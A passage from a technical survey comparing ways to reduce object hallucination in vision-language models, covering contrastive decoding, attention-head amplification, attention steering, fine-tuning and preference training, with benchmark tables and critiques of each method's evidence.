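The subtraction can also strengthen the wrong answer. If the noisy scores were 3.5 for "fridge" and 4.0 for "toaster", the VCD scores would be 6.5 and 5.0, tripling the lead of "fridge". VCD helps only if the noise lowers the right word's score more than the wrong word's.

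The formula is closer to head amplification than it looks. One can rewrite it as

$$\ell_{\text{VCD}}(w) = \ell'(w) + (1+\alpha)\big(\ell(w) - \ell'(w)\big),$$

so at the usual strength VCD applies a gain of 2 to the difference between the two runs. Vankadaru and DuTell's operation has the same form, with a head's average output in place of the noisy run. But they changed heads inside the network, where later layers can still process the result, while VCD changes the final scores. VHR subtracts nothing and doubles a head's whole output.

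### Access and cost

VCD can treat the network as a black box. The user needs to send a clear and a noisy version of the image, each with the same text written so far, and read the scores of the candidate words. Log-probabilities work as well as raw scores, because within each run the two differ only by a constant. A service that returns only the few most probable words may not be enough, since a likely word in the clear run can be missing from the noisy run's list. VHR must read and change attention head outputs, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

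| | VCD | VHR |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Scores of the next word | Head outputs in chosen layers |
| Access needed | Token scores from two runs | Internal activations |
| Model runs for an answer of $n$ tokens | $2n$ | $n + 1$ |
| Protection against implausible words | Plausibility rule | None |
| Main ways to fail | Noise lowers the wrong words; confident errors survive | Heads carry wrong content; a high gain damages the text |

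Both VCD runs process every new token, and each needs its own key-value cache. This doubles the computation but not always the time per token, because hardware can often process the two runs in parallel. VHR's single extra run is short because it contains no image tokens. He et al. timed VHR against other methods and describe its extra computation as negligible over a whole answer.

### VCD makes captions worse than greedy decoding

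In He and colleagues' caption tests, VCD did worse than greedy decoding. It raised CHAIR-S from 49.68% to 51.92% on LLaVA-1.5, from 45.32% to 50.72% on InstructBLIP and from 29.08% to 30.80% on LLaVA-NeXT, while VHR lowered it on all three. The smaller increases with VCD are about the size of the variation between image samples, but CHAIR-S rose on every model.

Developers of a rival method can tune a baseline badly, so independent results matter. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) also found that VCD raised CHAIR-S under greedy decoding, from 21.6% to 25.4%. *ASCD* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) found increases on three models, from 53.2% to 56.8% on LLaVA-1.5, from 31.6% to 37.2% on LLaVA-NeXT and from 29.0% to 39.4% on Phi2-SigLIP. Both studies were also critical of VCD, but the agreement is still fairly convincing.

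Other contrastive methods did little better in He and colleagues' tests. CODE, which contrasts the image with the model's own description of it, lowered CHAIR-S by 1 to 2 points on the two LLaVA models, where its captions were also about five words shorter. It raised CHAIR-S by more than 5 points on InstructBLIP.

VCD is well regarded largely because of its POPE results and the baseline chosen for comparison. Leng and colleagues compared it with direct sampling, which picks each word at random according to its probability. Averaged over the three MSCOCO question sets, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 from 79.7 to 84.5. But in He and colleagues' tests, greedy decoding alone reached 84.98 on the same benchmark.

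### Where the POPE gains come from

Yin and colleagues traced VCD's gains on POPE to two causes unrelated to visual grounding. One is a general shift towards "yes". When they gave LLaVA-1.5 only the noisy images, it answered "yes" to 28% of the random MSCOCO questions, although "yes" is correct for 50% of them. VCD subtracts the scores from the noisy images, so it pushes the answer towards "yes" whatever the original image shows.

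This shift toward "yes" helps when a model answers "no" too often. On the random MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with greedy decoding. VCD raised that to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from another dataset, GQA, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

To see how far a mere shift could go, Yin and colleagues built two methods that could not improve the model's vision. One adds an instruction to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy in percent on the MSCOCO questions:

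| Questions | Greedy | VCD | "Yes" instruction | "Yes" when close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Popular | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| Adversarial | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.6 |

The crude second method matched or beat VCD on every set.

The other cause is the plausibility rule, which matters when the model samples its answers. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 was asked about a phone that was not in the picture and gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would sometimes give the wrong answer. The rule removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", so the model always answers "no". On the GQA questions, sampling with the rule but no contrast raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The rule therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain on the harder sets but only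 a little over half on the random one.

### Does the contrast detect hallucinations?

A trick that matches VCD's score does not prove that VCD works the same way. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested the contrast directly. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and took its "yes" answers, of which 257 were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. A useful contrast should push the hallucinated answers towards "no" and leave the correct ones alone.

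VCD's contrast pushed hallucinations and correct answers towards "yes" by almost the same amount (3.32 and 3.60 in log-odds). It made 96.5% of the hallucinations more likely. The size of the push barely distinguished the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. The pushes are similar partly because much of the information about the object survives the noise and so cancels in the subtraction.

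The test was sensitive enough to find a real effect. When Bendre and colleagues added an artificial push that did depend on whether the object was present, they could detect it at a strength of 0.15. VCD's average push was 24 times as large.

They then replaced the contrast with a constant, adding 0.84 to the score for "yes" on every question. This gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% for VCD. They chose the constant using the correct answers, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions leaves little room for overfitting. Replacing VCD's individual adjustments with their average, which requires no answers, raised accuracy to 86.48%, so varying the adjustment by image made VCD less accurate.

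For captions, Bendre and colleagues compared sampling, two contrastive methods, sampling with only the plausibility rule, and greedy decoding. One of the contrastive methods, self-introspective decoding (SID), weakens its second run by keeping only the least important image tokens. The table gives CHAIR-S in percent:

| Model | Sampling | VCD | SID | Rule only | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
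| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 29.4 |

VCD includes the plausibility rule, so the difference between those two columns is the effect of the subtraction, which made captions worse on all three models. The rule helps because it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, which had the lowest score throughout. At the usual threshold, it brings them only modestly closer. On LLaVA-Bench, the rule raised the word overlap between LLaVA-1.5's sampled and greedy answers from 34% to 41%.

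Bendre and colleagues also replaced VCD's adjustments with random noise of similar size, and CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. Random noise contains no information about the image, so its 2-point advantage over the rule alone is probably due to chance. With 500 captions, the standard error of CHAIR-S is about 2 points at this level.

They conclude that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination, but their evidence is weaker for methods other than VCD. SID's contrast separated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.691. As intended, it raised 58.7% of the real objects and lowered 61.2% of the invented ones among the ten most likely words at each step of LLaVA-1.5's captions. The analysis of internal layers also covers only one model and one benchmark.

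*CONCOR* (November 2026) supports this distinction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, made 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each with five objects to choose from. In the main test, only one of the five was in the image. A general shift towards "yes" can't help here, because the objects compete with each other. For each question, they checked whether the contrast raised the true object relative to the average of the absent ones. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was right 71.1% of the time without contrast, the results were:

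| Method | Contrast favours the true object (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy at triple strength (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| Misleading instruction (ICD) | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

AvisC builds its weakened run by altering image tokens according to how much attention they receive. It favoured the true object in at least 92% of questions on all four models in the study. The noise-based method, VCD, did worse than chance on this model, and tripling the strength made it worse. The instruction-based method was less reliable than its result here suggests, because on InstructBLIP-13B it favoured the true object only 5.6% of the time.

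Chen and colleagues measured accuracy from sampled answers, so part of the improvement may come from making the leading answer more probable, as the plausibility rule does. This objection doesn't apply to how often the contrast favoured the true object, because they computed that from the raw scores. Contrast can therefore carry useful visual information if the method of weakening the second run is well chosen, and VCD's poor results are mostly evidence against using noise to do it.

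### Combining contrast with attention steering

If the weakened run matters so much, one could build it inside the network. Wang, Aniri and colleagues noticed that noisy images and misleading instructions both move the model's attention from the image to the text. Their method, attention-steerable contrastive decoding (ASCD), makes this change directly. For every token, it runs the model in two altered versions:

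1. In the strengthened run, it increases attention to the image in heads that normally favour text.
2. In the weakened run, it reduces attention to the most-attended image tokens in all heads.
3. It combines the two sets of scores using the VCD formula and discards implausible words.

ASCD's rule for choosing heads is almost the opposite of VHR's. It ranks heads by their ratio of text attention to image attention on about 500 sample images, then strengthens image attention in the heads with the highest ratios. Amplifying the whole output of a text-focused head would mostly strengthen its text content, so ASCD has to change what the head attends to.

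On captions, ASCD did far better than VCD. With greedy decoding, it lowered CHAIR-S from 53.2% to 35.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 31.6% to 21.8% on LLaVA-NeXT and from 31.2% to 24.4% on Qwen2.5-VL. The relative reduction was 33% on LLaVA-1.5, the same as VHR's, and about twice VHR's on LLaVA-NeXT. The results table does not include caption length or the share of real objects mentioned, so some of the improvement could come from shorter or less detailed captions. ASCD left accuracy on TextVQA and GQA almost unchanged, while VCD lowered it by 2 to 3 points.

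The ablations provide less evidence about why the method works. In the strengthened run, using 32 text-focused heads gave better POPE scores than using 32 random heads or all heads. In the weakened run, suppressing the most-attended image tokens gave better CHAIR and POPE scores than suppressing the same number of random ones. The choice of tokens therefore matters for captions, but Wang and colleagues tested the choice of heads only on POPE. These comparisons also don't show how much of the improvement in captions comes from attention steering and how much comes from the contrast.

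ASCD takes more computation than VHR because it needs two runs for every token. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025) also say in the *ASCD* preprint that the method can't use FlashAttention, a fast implementation that avoids storing the full table of attention weights. This slows ASCD and increases its memory use, although the published version describes the overhead as negligible. VHR should be able to use FlashAttention because it scales head outputs after the attention step.

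### The same controls for head amplification

The studies of VCD suggest comparing any method of this kind with greedy decoding, testing it for a general shift towards "yes", and comparing it with a meaningless change of similar size. VHR passes the first of these checks, since He and colleagues measured its gains against greedy decoding.

VHR's POPE results can't settle the second, because He and colleagues' table gives only F1 scores, not how often the models answered "yes". Bendre and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.4 points with a constant that didn't depend on the image, so VHR's half-point gain in F1 on that model is no evidence of better grounding.

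ASCD's results show why this check is necessary. On POPE's adversarial questions, ASCD raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 from 82.3 to 83.0 but lowered its accuracy from 83.6% to 82.9%. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, these figures imply that "yes" answers rose from 43% to 50%, and that wrong "yes" answers about absent objects rose from about 9% to 17.5%. The model therefore invented more objects on these questions, even though its average F1 improved. The advantage of text-focused heads over random ones on POPE may partly reflect the same shift towards "yes".

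Captions are better evidence because they contain no yes/no answers to shift, but they still need the third check, which is to amplify random heads from the same layers. No published caption study appears to have done this. Vankadaru and DuTell did it for images that conflict with expectations, and the chosen heads clearly outperformed the random ones on only one of two datasets.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that amplifying random heads could lower CHAIR-S just by making the wording plainer. They had a model continue captions from either a plain opening or one with more descriptive words but no additional objects. The descriptive opening raised CHAIR-S in the continuation from 20.0% to 31.7%, although the two continuations were equally long. CHAIR-I barely changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%. Plainer wording is therefore probably not the whole explanation for VHR's results, because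 VHR also lowered CHAIR-I on LLaVA-1.5 by about a third.

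## How does it compare with fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new data, while head amplification leaves the weights unchanged. However, if the gains applied to the heads are fixed, editing the weights can produce exactly the same result.

### A fixed gain is a weight edit

Multiplying a head's output by $g$ has the same effect as multiplying its slice of the output matrix by $g$, since $(gA_h)W_h^O = A_h(gW_h^O)$. Anyone who always doubles the same heads could therefore double their slices once, save the model and run it without extra code. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a head's output has 128 coordinates and the residual stream has 4,096, so each slice holds 524,288 weights. Doubling 20 heads would change about 10.5 million weights, or 0.15% of the model.

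The change to each slice is $(g-1)W_h^O$. Fine-tuning could make this change too, but it could also make many others, including changes to the queries and keys that determine where a head attends. A gain can only enlarge, shrink or negate what the head already writes. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about text models in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They fold the amplification of a residual-stream direction into the weights, and note that this can't induce a feature that isn't already present.

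A fixed weight edit can't reproduce VHR, because the slice it needs, $g_h(x)W_h^O$, changes with the image and prompt $x$. In every layer it modifies, VHR selects 16 of 32 heads, and there are about 601 million possible selections per layer. A weight edit can't reproduce Vankadaru and DuTell's intervention either, because they changed heads only at the answer position, whereas a weight edit applies at every position.

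*Why Steering Works* (2026) describes both fine-tuning and steering as changes to a layer's weight matrix and bias, with activation steering changing only the bias. By that definition, multiplying a head's output by a fixed gain is closer to fine-tuning than to activation steering, because it rescales part of the weight matrix.

### Learning the gains

Training can also set the gains. One would start every gain at 1, freeze all the other weights and adjust the gains to lower the training loss $L$. If $r$ is the gradient of the loss at the residual stream and $y_h$ is the term that head $h$ adds, then at one position

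$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_h} = r \cdot y_h.$$

If this value is −0.3, raising the gain by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.03. Training therefore raises the gains of helpful heads and lowers those of harmful ones. VHR gives every selected head a gain of 2 and never sets a gain below 1. LLaVA-1.5-7B would have only 1,024 gains to learn, compared with about 7 billion weights.

Earlier methods applied this idea to text models. IA3, a 2022 method, learns one multiplier for each coordinate of the keys, the values and the inner activations of the feed-forward networks. A head gain is the special case in which all the value multipliers of one head are equal. LoFiT, a 2024 method, learns multipliers to find the heads that matter for a task, then learns a fixed vector to add to the output of each of those heads.

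Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, steered text models by applying a learned adjustment to the residual stream after each layer. Average accuracy was within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, although they trained only 0.04% as many parameters. This is weak evidence about a hand-picked gain of 2 in a vision-language model, because the adjustments were learned and the models were text models.

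The closest recent successor in vision-language models is *From Heads to Neurons*, in which Wang, Hu and Jiang learn scaling factors for feed-forward units separately for each task. No one appears to have published an attempt to reduce object hallucination by learning one gain per head. That experiment would take little compute and would show how far VHR's uniform gain is from optimal.

### Treating hallucination heads in two ways

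Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the closest direct comparison in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They looked for heads that cause hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, then corrected them either during text generation or by fine-tuning. Both corrections weaken the influence of text in harmful heads. Neither amplifies helpful heads, so the study compares fine-tuning with a method related to head amplification, rather than with amplification itself.

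To find the heads, Yang and colleagues had the model describe 1,500 MSCOCO training images and marked each object word as real or invented. They set one head's output to zero at a time and measured how much the probability of each kind of word fell. A head's score is

$$I_h = I_h^{\text{invented}} - I_h^{\text{real}}.$$

Suppose switching off a head lowers the probability of invented words by 1 point and that of real words by 1.5 points. The head contributes to hallucination, but its score is −0.5 because it contributes even more to correct words. When Yang and colleagues left out the subtraction, their decoding method lowered CHAIR-S only to 41.8%, while the full score lowered it to 29.6%.

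The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and later layers and gave text 4.75 times as much attention as the image. Ordinary training seems to change some of these heads slowly. When Yang and colleagues repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning, the attention patterns of the top three hallucination heads changed noticeably more slowly than those of the three lowest-ranked heads.

The decoding method checks the top 20 heads at every word. If a head puts more than 40% of its attention on text, the method sets its text attention to zero for that word. The fine-tuning method trains the queries and keys of the top 30 heads, along with the final layer that scores the words. For each word, it minimises

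$$-\log p(y_t) + \lambda \sum_h \log a_h^{\text{text}},$$

where $a_h^{\text{text}}$ is the head's total attention to text and $\lambda$ is 2. The first term preserves the model's ability to write, and the second penalises reliance on text.

The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Nocaps contains photographs of objects that MSCOCO lacks, MM-Vet tests six broad abilities, including reading and arithmetic, and BLEU measures word overlap with reference captions:

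| Measure | Unmodified | Decoding method | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-S, MSCOCO (%) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |
| CHAIR-I, MSCOCO (%) | 13.3 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| CHAIR-S, Nocaps (%) | 43.2 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| CHAIR-I, Nocaps (%) | 14.3 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| MM-Vet total | 31.4 | 34.3 | 32.5 |
| MME total | 1,792 | 1,812 | 1,813 |
| BLEU, Nocaps | 24.6 | 23.1 | 25.5 |
| Human rating of text quality (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.85 | 4.01 |

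The decoding method reduced hallucination by up to 1.7 times, the paper's headline figure, while fine-tuning reduced it by about 1.5 times. Fine-tuning did better on MiniGPT-4, where it lowered CHAIR-S from 40.6% to 32.0%, while the decoding method lowered it to 35.2%. Fine-tuning also raised that model's MM-Vet total by 5.1 points, compared with 1.6 for the decoding method.

Neither approach is clearly better at reducing hallucination, but fine-tuning lowered text quality less. The difference in quality is small but appears in both BLEU and the human ratings. Yang and colleagues do not report how many real objects the captions mention, so either method may have reduced hallucination partly by making the captions mention fewer objects.

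Extra training alone did not help. Fine-tuning 30 random heads raised CHAIR-S to 54.4%, and fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 56.3%. Training the selected heads' value matrices along with their queries and keys also made the results worse, raising CHAIR-I to 20.9%. A gain is equivalent to multiplying a head's value matrix by one number, which keeps the directions the head writes in. Training the matrix freely can change those directions, and Yang and colleagues suspect this disrupts the model.

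In one discouraging result for amplification, multiplying the hallucination heads' attention to the image by up to 3.5 did not reduce hallucination, while reducing their attention to text did. This may be because, even with image attention multiplied by 3.5, these heads would still attend to text about 1.4 times as much as to the image. VHR, which selects heads by how much they respond to the image, lowered CHAIR-S by 33% on the same model. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning lowered it by 32% and their decoding method by 43%, but the studies used different images, so these figures don't establish a ranking.

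### Teaching a model where to look

Unlike a gain, training can directly correct which part of the image a head attends to. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, add a penalty called KLAL to the usual loss for predicting words. It compares the model's attention across image patches with a target map that marks the relevant ones:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i^{(l)}}.$$

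Here $P_i$ is the target share for patch $i$, $Q_i^{(l)}$ is the share it receives in layer $l$, averaged over the heads, and $N$ is the number of layers. For two patches with targets of 90% and 10%, the penalty is about 0.37 if the model divides its attention equally and about 0.04 if it divides it 80% and 20%. The shares add up to 1 over the image patches, so the penalty depends on how the model distributes attention within the image, not on how much total attention the image gets.

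The targets come from existing annotations or from the geometry of synthetic images. If the question is how often two lines cross, the map marks the patches with the crossings. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned models with and without the penalty. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Task | Unmodified | Ordinary fine-tuning | With KLAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count line crossings | 47.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
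| Say whether a line connects two points | 49.6 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Locate a red square on a grid | 6.1 | 28.6 | 44.9 |
| Point to an object in a photograph | 16.8 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Find a described object (RefCOCO) | 90.1 | 90.7 | 91.5 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, KLAL scored 6.6 to 20.4 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the first four tasks. The grid results are the least certain because their scores are all multiples of 1/49, which suggests a test set of about 49 images. The 16-point gain may therefore represent only eight more correct answers.

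In the line-crossing task, the patches with the crossings received less attention than the average patch, both in the unmodified models and after ordinary fine-tuning. Only KLAL reversed this. Head amplification is therefore probably a poor fit for these tasks, but Esmaeilkhani and Latecki did not test it. They also do not report whether KLAL affects captions or other abilities.

KLAL worked best when applied to the average of all heads in every layer. Restricting it to five heads that already attended well to the image lowered accuracy on line crossings from 70.2% to 64.8%, only slightly above ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training a few heads worked far better than training everything. They were suppressing a specific fault, whereas KLAL teaches a skill the model mostly lacked, and heads that don't already attend well to the image may need to learn it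 too.

### Preference training

The most common form of fine-tuning against hallucination shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the more accurate one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right).$$

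The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. Their probabilities are $\pi$ under the model being trained and $\pi_0$ under the original model. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. With $\beta$ at 0.2, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.56.

This can produce much larger drops in hallucination than VHR. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested four publicly available versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B after preference training, on 500 MSCOCO images:

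| Version | CHAIR-I (%) | Real objects mentioned (%) | Object types per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 | 80.5 | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 84 |

The trained models invent fewer objects, but they also mention fewer real ones. To measure how much of the improvement comes from saying less, Lee made the original model stop earlier by raising the score of the token that ends a caption, until it mentioned the same share of real objects as each trained version. Across two sets of 500 images, stopping early reproduced 58% to 86% of the drop in CHAIR-I for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR.

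Some improvement remained at equal recall, the share of objects in the image that a caption mentions. RLAIF-V still scored 4.3 to 5.0 points lower on CHAIR-I than the shortened original captions, and CHAIR-DPO scored 2.4 to 4.6 points lower. Preference training therefore does more than make these two models cautious, but the remaining improvement is much smaller than the improvement in raw scores.

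RLAIF-V writes slightly longer captions than the original model but names a third fewer types of object, so caption length would not have revealed the drop. Making the captions longer doesn't restore the missing objects. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR continue writing, 94% to 96% of the additional object mentions repeated types already named in the caption.

This weakens the evidence for VHR, which lowered CHAIR-I on LLaVA-1.5 to 9.7% with captions of about the same length. In Lee's test, the original model reached about 7.6% by stopping early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall. The two studies used different images, and VHR may well have kept more of the real objects, but without knowing its recall we can't tell whether it beats early stopping.

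Lee found no significant change on MMStar, a test of general visual ability, for any of the trained models. RLAIF-V lost 3.4 to 5.6 points of accuracy on POPE. Shifting the original model's answers until it answered "yes" as often as RLAIF-V gave nearly the same accuracy, so the loss probably comes from greater caution about answering "yes".

### Trained and training-free methods on the same images

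Matched comparisons are rare. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six training-free methods on three models, but none of the six multiplies head outputs, and the paper left out methods that use training. It found a similar trade-off, in which lower hallucination usually came with fewer mentions of real objects. Detailed perception also got worse on MMStar, where only two of 18 combinations of model and method gained more than 1 point.

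Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) tested both approaches together in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. They selected the 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose removal most affected the probability of hallucinated words. They then used preference pairs to train a small adapter (extra weights added to the frozen original weights) for these heads. They also built a decoding-time controller that lowers the scores of object words when the same heads put less than 8% of their attention on the image.

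With captions of up to 128 tokens, the results on 400 images were:

| Method | CHAIR-S (%) | CHAIR-I (%) | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.3 | 17.9 | 84 |
| SPIN | 47.5 | 17.9 | 78 |
| VCD | 51.0 | 19.5 | 84 |
| Controller | 49.3 | 17.3 | 84 |
| Adapter | 22.3 | 9.5 | 45 |
| Adapter and controller | 21.5 | 9.2 | 44 |

The adapter did far better than any training-free method on CHAIR, but it nearly halved caption length. The preferred answers in its training data were short MSCOCO captions, so the model learned to be brief as well as accurate. In the main test, which had a lower token limit, captions from the combined method mentioned 70% of the real objects, compared with 78% for the unmodified model.

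As a control, Sandhu and colleagues trained an adapter for random heads from the same layers. On a separate set of 200 images, this adapter left CHAIR-S at 40%, while the one for the selected heads lowered it to 10%. That supports their choice of heads, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The selected-head adapter scored 26.5% on the 400 images of the main test, and the difference between 10% and 26.5% is too large to be chance alone.

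No published study appears to have compared amplifying head outputs with preference training on the same images at equal recall. Adding VHR to Lee's test would provide this comparison, since Lee's models all derive from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which He and colleagues also used.

### Data, compute and reversibility

Even if fine-tuning gives better results, head amplification is easier to try. The table compares what each approach needs on a model like LLaVA-1.5-7B:

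| Approach | Data | Training | Extra work per answer | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHR | None | None | One short run without the image | Switch it off |
| Fixed gain in the weights | Images for choosing the heads | None | None | Divide the weights by the gain |
| Fine-tuning hallucination heads | 1,500 labelled images to find the heads, then up to 25,600 examples | 200 steps | None | Restore the saved weights |
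| Preference training | Often many thousands of answer pairs | Several hours | None | Restore the weights or remove the adapter |

Preference training in *DA-DPO* (2026) used 180,000 pairs and took about 7 hours on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 22 hours on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Collecting the pairs can take additional work. For example, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) samples answers from the model itself and scores every sentence from one to four for the severity of any hallucination. Yang and colleagues' targeted training took less than 3% of the compute of LLaVA's original instruction tuning. Either amount of training is small for a developer who serves millions of answers, and the fine-tuned model then runs at normal speed.

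A fixed gain is easy to reverse until someone trains the model again. Glass and colleagues built a preference for short answers into the weights of five text models, then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. The three Llama models still gave short answers, but Qwen3-14B's answers regained most of their original length and SOLAR-10.7B's regained all of it. Fine-tuning had barely changed the edit itself, so these two models must have returned to longer answers by other means. A gain in a vision-language model might lose its effect in the same way, and dividing by the gain would no longer recover the original model.

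It is unclear which approach works better on unfamiliar images. On MSCOCO, Yang and colleagues' decoding method did better than their other method on both CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I. On Nocaps, it kept its lead on CHAIR-I, but the two methods had almost the same CHAIR-S. KLAL also transferred to some extent. After training on photographs with KLAL, Qwen2.5-VL located the red square in 19.3% of cases, compared with 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. VHR's per-image selection may help it adapt, but He and colleagues tested its captions only on MSCOCO.

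### Combining training with intervention

Using both can help, but the benefits don't simply add up. In Sandhu and colleagues' main test, adding the controller to the adapter lowered CHAIR-S from 26.5% to 23.0%. With the longer captions in the table above, the difference was less than a point. Adila and colleagues found that training weights and steering jointly gave little benefit at first because both learned nearly the same change. When they forced the two changes to be orthogonal, the combination did up to 3.8% better than either alone.

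Head amplification could be redundant in the same way. If training has already made the image-sensitive heads more influential, doubling their outputs may be enough to degrade the model's text. One would have to reselect the heads and retune the gain after training.

Lee tried a different combination, adding back objects that the original model had named with high confidence. With CHAIR-DPO, this raised the share of real objects mentioned from 64.6% to 79.5% on new images, close to the original model's 80.1%. But it also raised the share of invented objects from 7.6% to 25.0%, counting each type of object once per caption. The original model's share was 26.9%, so adding objects back undid most of the reduction from preference training.

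## What are the risks of steering a deployed model without retraining?

Developers usually test a model's accuracy and safety before they deploy it. If someone later amplifies some of its attention heads, those tests no longer cover the model people are using.

In experiments with vision-language models, amplifying attention heads with a gain of 4 broke LLaVA-1.5's captions, and heads that helped on one dataset often did no better than random heads on another. Most of the evidence on other side effects comes from text models steered by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Amplifying a head instead adds something that varies with the image and text, so the text-model results show what can go wrong with steering in general but may not apply to head amplification.

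### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) towards one of 67 behaviours at a time and measured the effect on the rest. The behaviours included concision, taking the initiative, disclosing uncertainty and detecting harmful intent. All the prompts were text.

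To get a steering direction, they took the model's average activations on prompts that express a behaviour and subtracted the average on prompts that suppress it. They added a multiple of this direction to the residual stream in one middle layer, at every token. For each direction, they found the range of strengths that left the text intact, then had the model answer each of 96 prompts four times at each of five strengths within that range. A separate language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

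The side effect on a behaviour is the slope of its score against steering strength, multiplied by the width of the range of strengths. For example, if the range is 4 units wide and each unit raises the concision score by 0.1, the side effect on concision is 0.4 points.

Steering one behaviour often changed others. Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern, mostly a shift between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

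These scores depend on an AI judge. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of 15 main behaviours. Readers may therefore notice fewer changes than the scores suggest.

The effects of steering were often asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each one affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

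This can happen because the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the direction that reveals it. Let $v_i$ be the steering direction for behaviour $i$, and let $r_j$ be a linear probe that reads the score of behaviour $j$ from a later layer. If a matrix $W$ approximates how a change travels from one layer to the other, the effect of steering $i$ on $j$ is roughly

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (Wv_i)\cdot r_j.$$

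Suppose $W$ leaves vectors unchanged. Let thoroughness have the steering direction (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and let uncertainty disclosure have the steering direction (0, 1) and the probe (1, 1). Steering towards thoroughness then raises the disclosure score by 1, but steering towards disclosure lowers the thoroughness score by 1.

The two steering directions in this example are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0, yet steering along either one affects the other behaviour. Cosine similarity is also the same in either order, so it can't predict when the two effects will be opposite. In the experiments, the best of several versions of the measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

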